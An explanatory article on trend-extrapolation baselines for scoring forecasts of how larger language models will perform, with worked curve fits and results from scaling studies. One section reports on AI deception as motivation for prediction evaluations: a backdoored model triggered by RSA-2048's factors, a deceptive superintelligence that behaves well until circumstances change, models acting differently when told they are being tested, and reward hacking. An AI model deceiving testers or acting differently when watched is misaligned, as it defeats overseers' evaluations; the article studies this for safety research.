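# Trend-extrapolation baselines for judging mechanistic forecasts across model scale

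## Forecasts across model scale as a test of understanding

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in many sizes. Bigger models trained on more text mostly score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the scores often rise so regularly that anyone can plot them and extend the line to the next model. Researchers also try to explain the scores by looking for the process inside a network that produces a behaviour, or for the feature of a task that makes it hard. These explanations are easy to come up with but hard to check. One way to check them is to study small models, write down a forecast of what a larger one will do, and then run the larger model to compare.

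A correct forecast is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because a researcher can also make a forecast by extending a fitted curve, without claiming to explain why the curve has its shape. This kind of forecast is called a *trend baseline*, and a researcher earns credit for understanding only if their forecast beats it.

### Prediction evaluations

Safety researchers call the general form of this test a *prediction evaluation*. A developer or other actor sees the results of some tests on a model and forecasts the results of others without running them. A judge then grades the forecasts against the model's actual behavior. The grade rates the forecaster, so a developer with a bad model can still pass by correctly predicting that it is bad.

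The idea came from a concern that behavioural safety tests may fail on a model that is trying to deceive its testers, because the testers then face a capable adversary. Evan Hubinger (2023) raised this concern in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* and proposed also testing whether developers can show that they understand what sort of model they got and why. Nobody knew how to measure that understanding. Hubinger wanted a measure that favoured no particular research method and demanded more understanding as models became more capable. Hubinger listed forecasting a model's behaviour in new situations as one candidate but thought it inadequate, and objected when a reader summarised the whole proposal as a test of how well developers predict behaviour.

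Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was more hopeful and set out a procedure in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024). The example is a hypothetical licensing regime in which developers need a regulator's approval before releasing certain high-risk models. The developer submits a model and its own test results. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs, and puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run them. The regulator then describes each test in detail and asks the developer to predict whether the model will succeed. If the developer is right only about half the time, it has done no better than chance, and the regulator might ask for more testing, attach conditions to the release or block it.

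Chan suggests a higher bar than a coin flip, which is to compare a developer's predictions with those of an independent control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its training compute and size. A developer who predicts worse than this group probably has little understanding of how the model's results generalise. *Pando* (2026) applies a similar standard to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. It scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behaviour over baselines that treat the model as a black box.

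The control group matters more than its brief mention in Chan's appendix suggests. Chan lists scaling laws, which are curves relating a model's performance to its size, data or compute, among the techniques a developer might use to make predictions. A developer could therefore predict well by extending a curve, without understanding anything further. Comparing the developer with the control group can reveal this only if the control group also extends the curve, which requires giving its members the scores of earlier models as well as basic information about the new one.

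### From new questions to bigger models

Chan varies the questions put to a single model, whereas a forecast across scale applies the same questions to different models. This requires a *scale split*, which divides models by size or training compute so that the forecaster works from the smaller ones and is tested on the larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a simple split. They fitted their curves on models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and reserved models with 268 million for the final test. A *held-out model* is one whose result the forecaster may not see before making the forecast.

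Size alone is a poor measure of scale, because a small model can train for a long time. Researchers more often use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. A good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

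During that training the model practises one thing, guessing the next token. *Training loss* is its average error at this, and lower is better. For each token the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would bring the loss down to 0.69. (Researchers usually measure it on text kept out of training, despite the name.)

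Extending a curve works best for predicting loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this in particle physics, with models that learn from collision data instead of text. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and used it to predict the loss of five later models, the largest of which took 113 times as much compute. The worst prediction was off by 0.66%.

Scores on particular tasks are harder to extrapolate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argues that extrapolation from the small models cannot predict them. With an *emergent capability* in this sense, performance stays near chance across the smaller models and then rises abruptly. Multi-digit arithmetic is a standard example, and *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning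 in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) adds word unscrambling and questions in Persian. It also reports that safety researchers care about emergence because a dangerous capability could appear the same way, with no warning in the smaller models.

Some of the abruptness comes from how answers are scored, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and, for simplicity, that a model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90% over three model sizes, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The same steady improvement in digits looks like a jump when only whole answers are scored. Better scoring does not make every task scale predictably, though. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

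A *mechanistic hypothesis* is a claim about the internal process, or the structure of the task and data, that produces a behaviour. It must be specific enough to imply what other models will do. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a good example in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They gave models a sequence to repeat and recorded when in training each model first continued it correctly. They used five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size from different random starting points. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

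The ability appeared suddenly, at the same time as several attention heads changed. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and these went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the previous token or the token to copy. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the change, that version gained most of the missing ability. They hypothesize that learning these patterns is the bottleneck, and that larger models learn them sooner and more reliably.

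This is careful work, and the transplant is real evidence about mechanism. Suppose someone uses it to make a *mechanistic forecast*, a prediction derived from the hypothesis before the result is known. They predict that a model with a billion parameters will learn to repeat sequences even earlier. This is probably correct, but a person who had never heard of attention heads would make the same forecast by extending the existing trend in a plot of learning time against model size.

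### A ruler on the plot

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose three models score 40%, 50% and 60% on a reasoning test, and each took ten times the training compute of the one before. A researcher examines the models and concludes that bigger ones keep track of more facts at once, so the next model, trained with another tenfold increase in compute, will score higher than 60%. A colleague extends the line through the three scores and predicts 70%. The new model scores 69%.

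Both were right. The result should raise anyone's confidence in the researcher's story only if it was more likely with the story true than with the story false. In odds form,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the story is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false).

Suppose the score had a 95% chance of rising if the story was true. If the story was false, whatever had driven the trend so far would most likely have kept it going, so the chance was still about 95%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even twenty such successes would not change the odds that the story is true.

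Suppose instead that the researcher had found that the test depends on depth, the number of layers a network has. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes one such task, a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. If the fourth model is wider than the third but no deeper, the researcher should forecast that the score will stay near 60%, while extrapolating the trend still gives 70%. If the chance of a flat score is 70% when the depth explanation is true and 5% when it is false, a flat score multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by 14. Unlike the first forecast, this one also puts the explanation at risk, because a score of 70% would count heavily against it.

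Forecasts can be quite accurate without any theory behind them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known test scores and predicted them from the rest of a large table of models and tests, with a median error of 7.6% across 84 models. The method includes no account of how any model works, so an 8% error from someone who claims to have one is not impressive by itself.

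### Does the skill carry over to the dangerous cases?

Hubinger's main objection was that a forecaster may beat trend extrapolation without learning to predict what safety researchers most want to know, which is whether a model will turn on its developers once it has a good opportunity. It is unclear why skill at predicting behaviour on ordinary tasks should transfer to that question, and nobody can test the question directly. Hubinger pointed to a thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that factoring it is meant to be infeasible, and then behaves badly. Testers can't trigger the bad behaviour because they can't supply the factors. Hubinger added that prediction may not require understanding, because a forecaster could train another, similar model and watch what it does.

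Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, took the other side in June 2023 and proposed a much stricter test. A developer would have to predict the probabilities its model assigns to possible next tokens, on hundreds of prompts from the government, without running the model. The developer could use other AI systems to help only if it could predict them to the same standard, which rules out the similar model. Turner granted that knowing the statistics of web text would help a forecaster somewhat, but argued that bringing the error below a certain level would require modeling the relevant circuits in the network, at least implicitly. The forecaster would therefore recover an important part of the algorithm the model runs. Turner also doubted that anything like the RSA-2048 model would arise in practice.

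Hubinger replied with the example of a deceptive superintelligence that predicts text almost perfectly because doing so serves its plans. A forecaster who treated it as a perfect text predictor could be right every time until the situation changed and it stopped pretending. Turner came to agree that passing the test would not be enough to call a model safe, and kept the test as one evaluation among several.

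Hubinger argued more convincingly about safety guarantees, but Turner's point about precision is still useful here, partly because it weakens the case for using forecasts across scale as a test of understanding. A person might well have to learn how a network works to predict thousands of token probabilities, but plainly doesn't have to in order to predict one test score for one larger model.

Later experiments complicate both positions. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave it in others, such as home repair. After a standard transformation, the rates in the two domains were linearly related, and about the same line fitted models from different developers. Lines fitted without a given model predicted that model's rates with a median R² of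 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. Harmful behaviour in one domain can therefore be forecast from behaviour in another, which slightly eases Hubinger's worry. But these forecasts used no information about circuits, which counts against Turner's hope if the forecasts are this coarse. Anyone can also test a model by asking it about home repair, so the result does not cover the cases Hubinger had in mind.

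Those cases require a model to distinguish a test from real use, which many models can do. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that one sentence announcing an alignment test made models from 13 developer families less warlike in their judgements. This need not involve deception, but it means a forecaster who practises on test results is learning how models behave when tested.

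Extrapolating a trend may also fail to predict the ability itself. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, concluded that awareness of being tested rises predictably with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such regularity in 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which Chaudhary and colleagues had left out. The internal signal of this awareness rose, fell and partly recovered as the Qwen models grew, and it weakened across three sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

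### A baseline and a scoring rule

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters whether training a given model further on a given dataset would make it noticeably more prone to a given fault, such as flattery or deception. They reserved the five most capable of their 17 models for the test. The fault emerged in only about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time, well above the 50% expected from a coin flip, without understanding anything about the models. A test of understanding therefore needs a baseline forecast made from the same basic information but without a theory.

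The test also needs a scoring rule, which turns forecasts and results into a number. Chen and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the fault emerged, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Their best forecaster scored 0.134, far better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time but only modestly better than the roughly 0.17 from answering 22% every time.

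The scoring rule also affects what forecasters say. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, but that a regulator who punishes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Forecasters can also benefit from being vague. If a model scores 69%, then "higher than 60%" and "between 65% and 72%" are both correct, so whoever designs the rule has to decide how much more credit the second forecast should get.

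## Curves fitted to training compute

The simplest trend baselines fit a curve to the training compute and scores of small models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) counts such direct fits, along with fits on release date, among the simplest ways to forecast performance on a benchmark (a standard test). It contrasts them with two-step methods, which first predict a general measure of capability.

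An invented example shows how much the choice of curve matters. Three models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations score 10%, 18% and 31% on a test. The task is to forecast the score of a fourth model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times as many as the third.

### From the last score to a straight line

The easiest forecast repeats the score of the largest small model, which gives 31%. It has no parameters to fit. It is a poor forecast on a test where scores climb steadily, so beating it there proves little. It compares better with a fitted curve where the small models have stopped improving or have not started, because the curve can then be steeper than the data justify.

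A log-linear fit draws a straight line through the scores. With Q for the score, C for training compute and x = log₁₀ C, it has two free parameters, a and b:

Q = a + b·x

Least squares, the usual method, picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The slope b is the sum of (x − mean x)(Q − mean Q) divided by the sum of (x − mean x)². The line must pass through the point (mean x, mean Q), which determines a. Here the mean of x is 21, the mean score is 19.7%, and the slope is 21 ÷ 2 = 10.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The fourth model's x is 3 above the mean, so its predicted score is 19.7 + 3 × 10.5, or about 51%.

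No straight line can fit at every scale, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100%. This one predicts negative scores for models trained with a little over 10¹⁹ operations, and scores above 100% before 10²⁹. Between those extremes its predictions are reasonable guesses, and with only two parameters it is hard to overfit.

### Curves with a floor and a ceiling

A sigmoid fit respects the limits. It uses the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1:

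Q = F + (U − F)·σ(a + b·x)

F is the floor, usually the score from guessing (25% on a test with four options per question). U is the ceiling, which can be below 100% if some questions have wrong answer keys. The curve has four free parameters (F, U, a and b), which is too many to fit to three models, so the forecaster normally fixes F and U in advance and fits only a and b.

One way to fit them is to rescale each score to p = (Q − F)/(U − F) and take the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the curve into a straight line. The forecaster fits that line, extends it and converts the result back to a score. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, the three log-odds are −2.20, −1.52 and −0.80. The fitted line rises by about 0.70 per tenfold increase in compute and reaches 0.59 at 10²⁴, which converts to 64%. A score of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, so most people use a computer to find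 the a and b that best fit the raw scores.

The sigmoid ends up 13 points above the line because it keeps getting steeper until it reaches 50%. Setting its floor at 5% raises its forecast to 74%, and setting its ceiling at 60% lowers the forecast to 51%. Each version fits all three small models to within 0.7 points.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a power law for the logarithm of the score:

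−ln Q = A / C^α

Its two free parameters are A and α. Taking logarithms again gives ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α·ln C, so this too is a straight-line fit. In the example, −ln Q falls from 2.30 to 1.71 to 1.17, a drop of about 29% per tenfold step. Extending that trend to 10²⁴ gives 0.60, or a score of 55%. This curve is also S-shaped against log compute, but it is steepest at a score of 37%, compared with 50% for the sigmoid above, so it starts to level off sooner.

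For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first correct for guessing by replacing Q with (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random). They estimate Q_random from ten tiny models, each trained with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations.

The most flexible of these curves is the broken power law, which Caballero and colleagues introduced in 2023. With one bend it is

Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

and has six free parameters. Setting a aside, the curve on a plot with two logarithmic axes is a straight line with a slope of −c₀, which bends near compute d and continues with a slope of −(c₀ + c₁). The parameter f makes the bend sharp or gradual, and a is a constant offset.

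Three scores cannot determine the curve's six parameters. A version with no bend, in which the score grows by a factor of 1.76 per tenfold step in compute, comes within 0.3 points of every small model's score and gives 97% at 10²⁴. A version that goes flat just above 10²² fits equally well and gives roughly 31%. More data helps less if it all comes from a narrow range of compute. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) describe how the same problem affects loss curves. When a forecaster fits a sum of several power laws to a narrow range of small runs, the terms look nearly alike over that range, and noise in the runs becomes a large error in the extrapolation.

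| Baseline | Parameters fitted | Largest miss on the three small models | Forecast at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0 | – | 31% |
| Log-linear | 2 | 1.7 points | 51% |
| Sigmoid, 0 to 100% | 2 | 0.2 points | 64% |
| Sigmoid, 5 to 100% | 2 | 0.7 points | 74% |
| Sigmoid, 0 to 60% | 2 | 0.6 points | 51% |
| Power law in −ln Q | 2 | 0.9 points | 55% |
| Broken power law | 6 | can be 0 | undetermined |

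The data don't support picking the sigmoid with the 0.2-point miss over the other curves. If the test has 500 questions, a score near 18% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is as large as the line's worst miss. The three small models' scores therefore provide little basis for choosing among these curves, though the curves' forecasts range from 51% to 74% even without the last value and the broken power law.

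### How well the direct fits forecast

Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested their curve by training 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They scored the models on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. To test extrapolation, they fitted each curve to runs that used 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then forecast held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

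The power law missed by 2.0 points on average and the broken power law by 2.5. Each was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simpler curve's advantage is slight, and it comes mainly from avoiding the worst misses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the power law was off by 5.6 points and the broken power law by 8.1. On LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, the broken power law was off by 0.4 points and the power law by 2.6. The broken power law followed the fitted runs more closely on average, but that didn't improve its forecasts.

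These are good forecasts, and a mechanistic forecast over the same range would have to be very precise to beat them. But they extrapolate to only 6.7 times the compute, and a curve that does well over that distance can still be the wrong one for a longer distance. In the invented example, a model with 6.7 times the compute of the third would score 39% by the line, 41% by the power law and 44% by the 0-to-100% sigmoid. That is a spread of 5 points, compared with 13 at a hundred times the compute.

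Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why the power law fits. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. When fitting the power law, they excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. On a hard test, this rule can exclude all the small models.

### When every small model scores near zero

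If models trained with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP both score about 1%, their scores give almost no information about when the curve will rise or how steeply. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, using parameter count instead of compute. The curve predicted almost 100% at 32 billion parameters, but the actual score was 12%. A forecast that simply repeated the second model's score of under 1% would have missed by only about 11 points.

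Their solution is to make the test easier in controlled steps until the small models can do some of it. A *hint level* H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of help:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and H is the fraction shown.
- Masking puts in the whole solution but blanks out a random share of the words, and H is the fraction left visible.
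- Logit mixing brings in a stronger "teacher" model that has the solution in front of it. Before each token is chosen, H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens go on top of the model's own.

The solutions for truncation and masking stop short of the final answer, so the model still has work to do.

The most informative results come from Delphi, an open series of models trained by one recipe at twelve levels of compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² operations scores between 0.5% and 2%, with no apparent trend. When the models are shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ upward scores above 7%, and scores rise smoothly with compute. The small models evidently differed in ability, but the original test was too hard to show it.

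van Adrichem and colleagues then fit a single formula to all the scores, hinted and unhinted:

Q = max(F, L + (U − L)·σ(b₁·x + b₂·H + b₃))

F is the flat score that models get before the ability emerges, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ set its position and steepness. These six numbers are fitted to a whole family of models. The formula adds compute and help together, so help can substitute for compute at a fixed rate. If b₁ were 0.7 and b₂ were 2.8, for example, raising H from 0 to 1 would be worth four tenfold increases in compute, and a 10¹⁹ model with a full hint should match a 10²³ model with none. The steepness can therefore be estimated from hinted scores while the unhinted scores are still flat. The forecast for the original test uses the large model's compute and sets H to zero.

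The formula with logit mixing, fitted to Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ operations, forecast the 10²³ model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. When the ordinary sigmoid was fitted to just the three smallest models, its forecast was too high. This change in the direction of the error suggests that the data barely constrained the curve.

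Hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and four families of finished models, on GSM8K, AIME and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts predicted the largest model's score more accurately than the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons.

The figure of 21 points shows the ordinary sigmoid at a disadvantage, because the main comparison left out cases where every model in a family already scored above zero, and those give an ordinary curve the most usable data. The averaged forecast is accurate partly because errors cancel. On Delphi, at distances beyond tenfold, masking came out well below the true score and truncation well above it. The method also needs repeated training runs. With up to three runs per level of compute, the logit-mixing forecasts on Delphi missed by 3.3 points on average, but with only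 the original runs, mostly one per level, they missed by 10.2.

A control experiment helps explain why hints work. In it, the model is given the correct answer with probability H. A model that scores Q₀ unaided then scores H + (1 − H)·Q₀, so all models that score zero unaided follow the same line as H rises. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved that this kind of help cannot improve a forecast, and in their tests, forecasts based on it were very poor. A hint is useful only if a stronger model can exploit it better than a weaker one.

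These fits don't explain how a model solves a word problem. The formula would look the same whether the models were learning arithmetic, learning to read questions more carefully or memorising common types of problem. But the fits set a baseline that a forecast based on an explanation should beat. Suppose a researcher studied the Delphi models up to 10²⁰, worked out what held them back on GSM8K and forecast 18% for the largest one. The forecast would miss by 8 points. Because the ordinary sigmoid missed by 13, this might look like evidence of insight into an emergent capability. But the hinted fit missed by only 3, so the forecast's accuracy alone wouldn't show that insight.

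The hinted baseline isn't always available, because truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to each question, and logit mixing also needs a suitable teacher. A tendency such as flattery has no obvious equivalent of a half-finished solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could help with complex behaviours such as reward hacking, where a model games its training objective, but they haven't tested this.

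### Errors on the horizontal axis

In a series like Delphi, the developer knows the compute of every run and keeps the recipe fixed. Outside such a series, recipes vary, so the same amount of compute can produce quite different results.

It can go into a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for a long time. Krajewski and colleagues handle this by splitting compute into parameters N and training tokens D:

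−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They held out their largest runs and the runs with the most tokens per parameter (160, compared with 20 in their main experiments). The four-parameter formula's predictions for these runs were off by an average of 1.8 points. When they trained models on general web text instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on the code and mathematics tests fell to chance level.

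Training methods change too, and some improvements help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. In his made-up numbers, the design is equivalent to using 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. A gain like that would be hard to predict from small models. In the running example, a fourfold gain equals 0.6 of a tenfold step, which would put the new model 6 points above the straight line without changing its compute figure.

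A curve fitted to a model's total compute also counts every operation equally, regardless of which stage of training used it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* discusses o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. This reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had used for the initial training of GPT-4o, yet each operation appears to have improved the model far more.

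The compute figure may also be wrong, because leading developers usually keep it private for competitive reasons and outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of models, calculates the number of operations from a model's design and training data when enough is known about them. Otherwise it estimates compute from the hardware and how long it ran, which typically requires more assumptions.

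Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some of them far fewer. McCandlish also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If he is right, Claude models would sit above a trend line fitted to other companies' models even if the compute figures were exact.

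Willison (2025) reproduced an earlier correction of the same kind, from a writer who had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶-operation model and then heard from Anthropic that it was not.

The effect of errors in compute estimates on a forecast depends on which estimates are wrong. If every estimate in the running example were three times too high, the forecasts would stay the same, because the curves depend only on the ratios. If only the fourth model's estimate were three times too high, correcting it would lower the line's forecast from 51% to 46% and the 0-to-100% sigmoid's from 64% to 56%. If only the third model's estimate were three times too high, correcting it would make the line steeper, and its forecast at 10²⁴ would be 61%. Anyone who fits a curve to public estimates should therefore refit it over the plausible range for each model before concluding that a rival forecast is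 better by a few points.

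## Curves fitted through training loss

Training loss partly measures the result of training, whereas compute measures only the resources used. A developer with a better design, or a better balance between model size and data, reaches a lower loss for the same compute, and a forecaster can work from that loss without knowing what lowered it. Forecasters usually use loss in a *two-step fit*, with one curve from compute to loss and a second from loss to task score.

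### From compute to loss to score

The first curve is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove, because even a perfect model can't always guess the next word. The rest, A / C^α, shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−α). Some forecasters restrict these numbers in advance. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), for example, keeps α between 0.05 and 0.60 and E at zero or above.

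The second curve is a sigmoid in loss:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the floor, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. Scores rise as loss falls, so k is negative when a is positive.

Suppose the three small models in the running example, which scored 10%, 18% and 31%, had losses of 2.80, 2.50 and 2.29. The second drop in loss is 0.7 times the first. If that ratio holds, the floor E is 1.80, α is about 0.155, and the loss at 10²⁴ operations will be 2.04. Fitting the second curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100% gives k ≈ −2.7, L₀ ≈ 1.97 and a forecast score of 46%.

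The direct sigmoid with the same floor and ceiling forecast 64%. Both fits come within 1.5 points of every small model, so the gap between their forecasts comes from their assumptions. The direct sigmoid adds the same amount to the log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute, while the two-step fit adds the same amount for every equal drop in loss. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less as the loss approaches its floor.

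Real fits use far more data. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast two finished models with 7 and 13 billion. The small models together took less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones. For the first step they split compute into parameters N and training tokens D:

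L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Their L is a *task loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to a test, per byte of text. For the second step they used about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each checkpoint provides one loss and one score, so this step needs no extra training runs. They smoothed the values, dropped the first tenth of each run because it was too noisy, and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve from degenerating on difficult tasks. They then fitted a, b, k and L₀ for each task by least squares.

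Their forecasts missed by about 4 points on average over eight multiple-choice tasks, and by less than 2 points on four of them. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) did better on a composite score by fitting 17 tasks separately and then averaging. It forecast 0.384 for a held-out model that scored 0.387. A composite is easier to forecast because misses in opposite directions on different tasks partly cancel.

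### How an error in the loss reaches the score

A small error in the forecast loss changes the forecast score by roughly

score error ≈ a · |k| · p(1 − p) · loss error,

where p is how far up the S-curve the model sits, from 0 at the floor to 1 at the ceiling. The effect is largest halfway up, where p(1 − p) is one quarter, and nearly vanishes at either end. In the running example, a loss forecast that is 0.05 too high lowers the score forecast by about 3 points. On a task with a much steeper curve, say k = −20, an error of only 0.02 halfway up would cost 10 points.

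Errors of this size are easy to make. If the middle model's loss were 2.51 instead of 2.50, the large model's forecast loss would fall from 2.04 to 2.00, and its forecast score would rise from 46% to 49%.

Bhagia and colleagues measured the two steps separately for their 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives some of their errors as percentages of the true value.

| Task | Forecast of the loss | Score, from the measured loss | Score, from the forecast loss |
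|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

On ARC-Challenge both errors lowered the forecast, so they added up. On Social IQa and Winogrande they had opposite effects, and the full forecast was more accurate than its second step. A two-step forecast can therefore be accurate even when both of its curves fit badly. The small models gave some warning of this trouble, because second-step errors were larger on tasks whose loss varied more between the last few checkpoints of the largest small model, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten tasks.

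The baseline's error also depends on which loss is used. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on C4, a large collection of web text, the error fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Anyone who picks the loss after seeing the results can therefore make this baseline look strong or weak.

Researchers disagree about whether predicting loss first improves forecasts of benchmark scores. Bhagia and colleagues also tried forecasting scores from parameters and tokens in a single step, and missed by more than 30 points on average. Krajewski and colleagues found that their direct power law extrapolated better than a two-step fit to the same models. They attribute this to errors compounding across the two stages. But they used a new direct formula and extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute, whereas Bhagia and colleagues forecast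 larger models that took roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model. Neither result establishes which baseline is more accurate at a given extrapolation distance.

### Forecast loss and measured loss

When the large model has finished training but has not yet been tested, a baseline can put its measured loss straight into the second curve instead of predicting the loss. This baseline uses more information than one that starts from compute, and it is usually harder to beat. On the eight main tasks of Bhagia and colleagues, using the measured loss cut the average error from 5.9% to 3.7%, although it made the forecast worse on two of them.

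Suppose the large model in the running example turns out to have a loss of 1.99 and a score of 50%. A researcher who forecast 48% from a mechanistic hypothesis was closer than the full two-step fit, which gave 46%, but further off than the second curve applied to the measured loss, which gives 49%. If the researcher made the forecast before training began, the fair comparison is with the two-step fit. A researcher who could already examine the trained model could also have measured its loss, so their forecast should be compared with the second curve.

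A researcher can beat the first baseline just by predicting that the model will train unusually well, but to beat the second, they need to know something about the task that the loss doesn't capture.

Measuring the task loss comes close to looking at the result, because it means running the large model on the test questions and their answers. The loss on general text reveals much less about the result.

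### Models with equal loss

The argument for using loss rests largely on an older experiment. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted score against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

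On eight of the twelve sets, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Du and colleagues proposed redefining emergent abilities as those that are absent at higher losses and present at lower ones.

Du and colleagues also tested whether all-or-nothing scoring produced the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested for emergence in general. On MMLU and C-Eval, they measured the probability a model assigned to the correct option, which can improve gradually. That probability also began to rise only once loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score fell earlier, but they point out that it can fall without any real improvement on the task.

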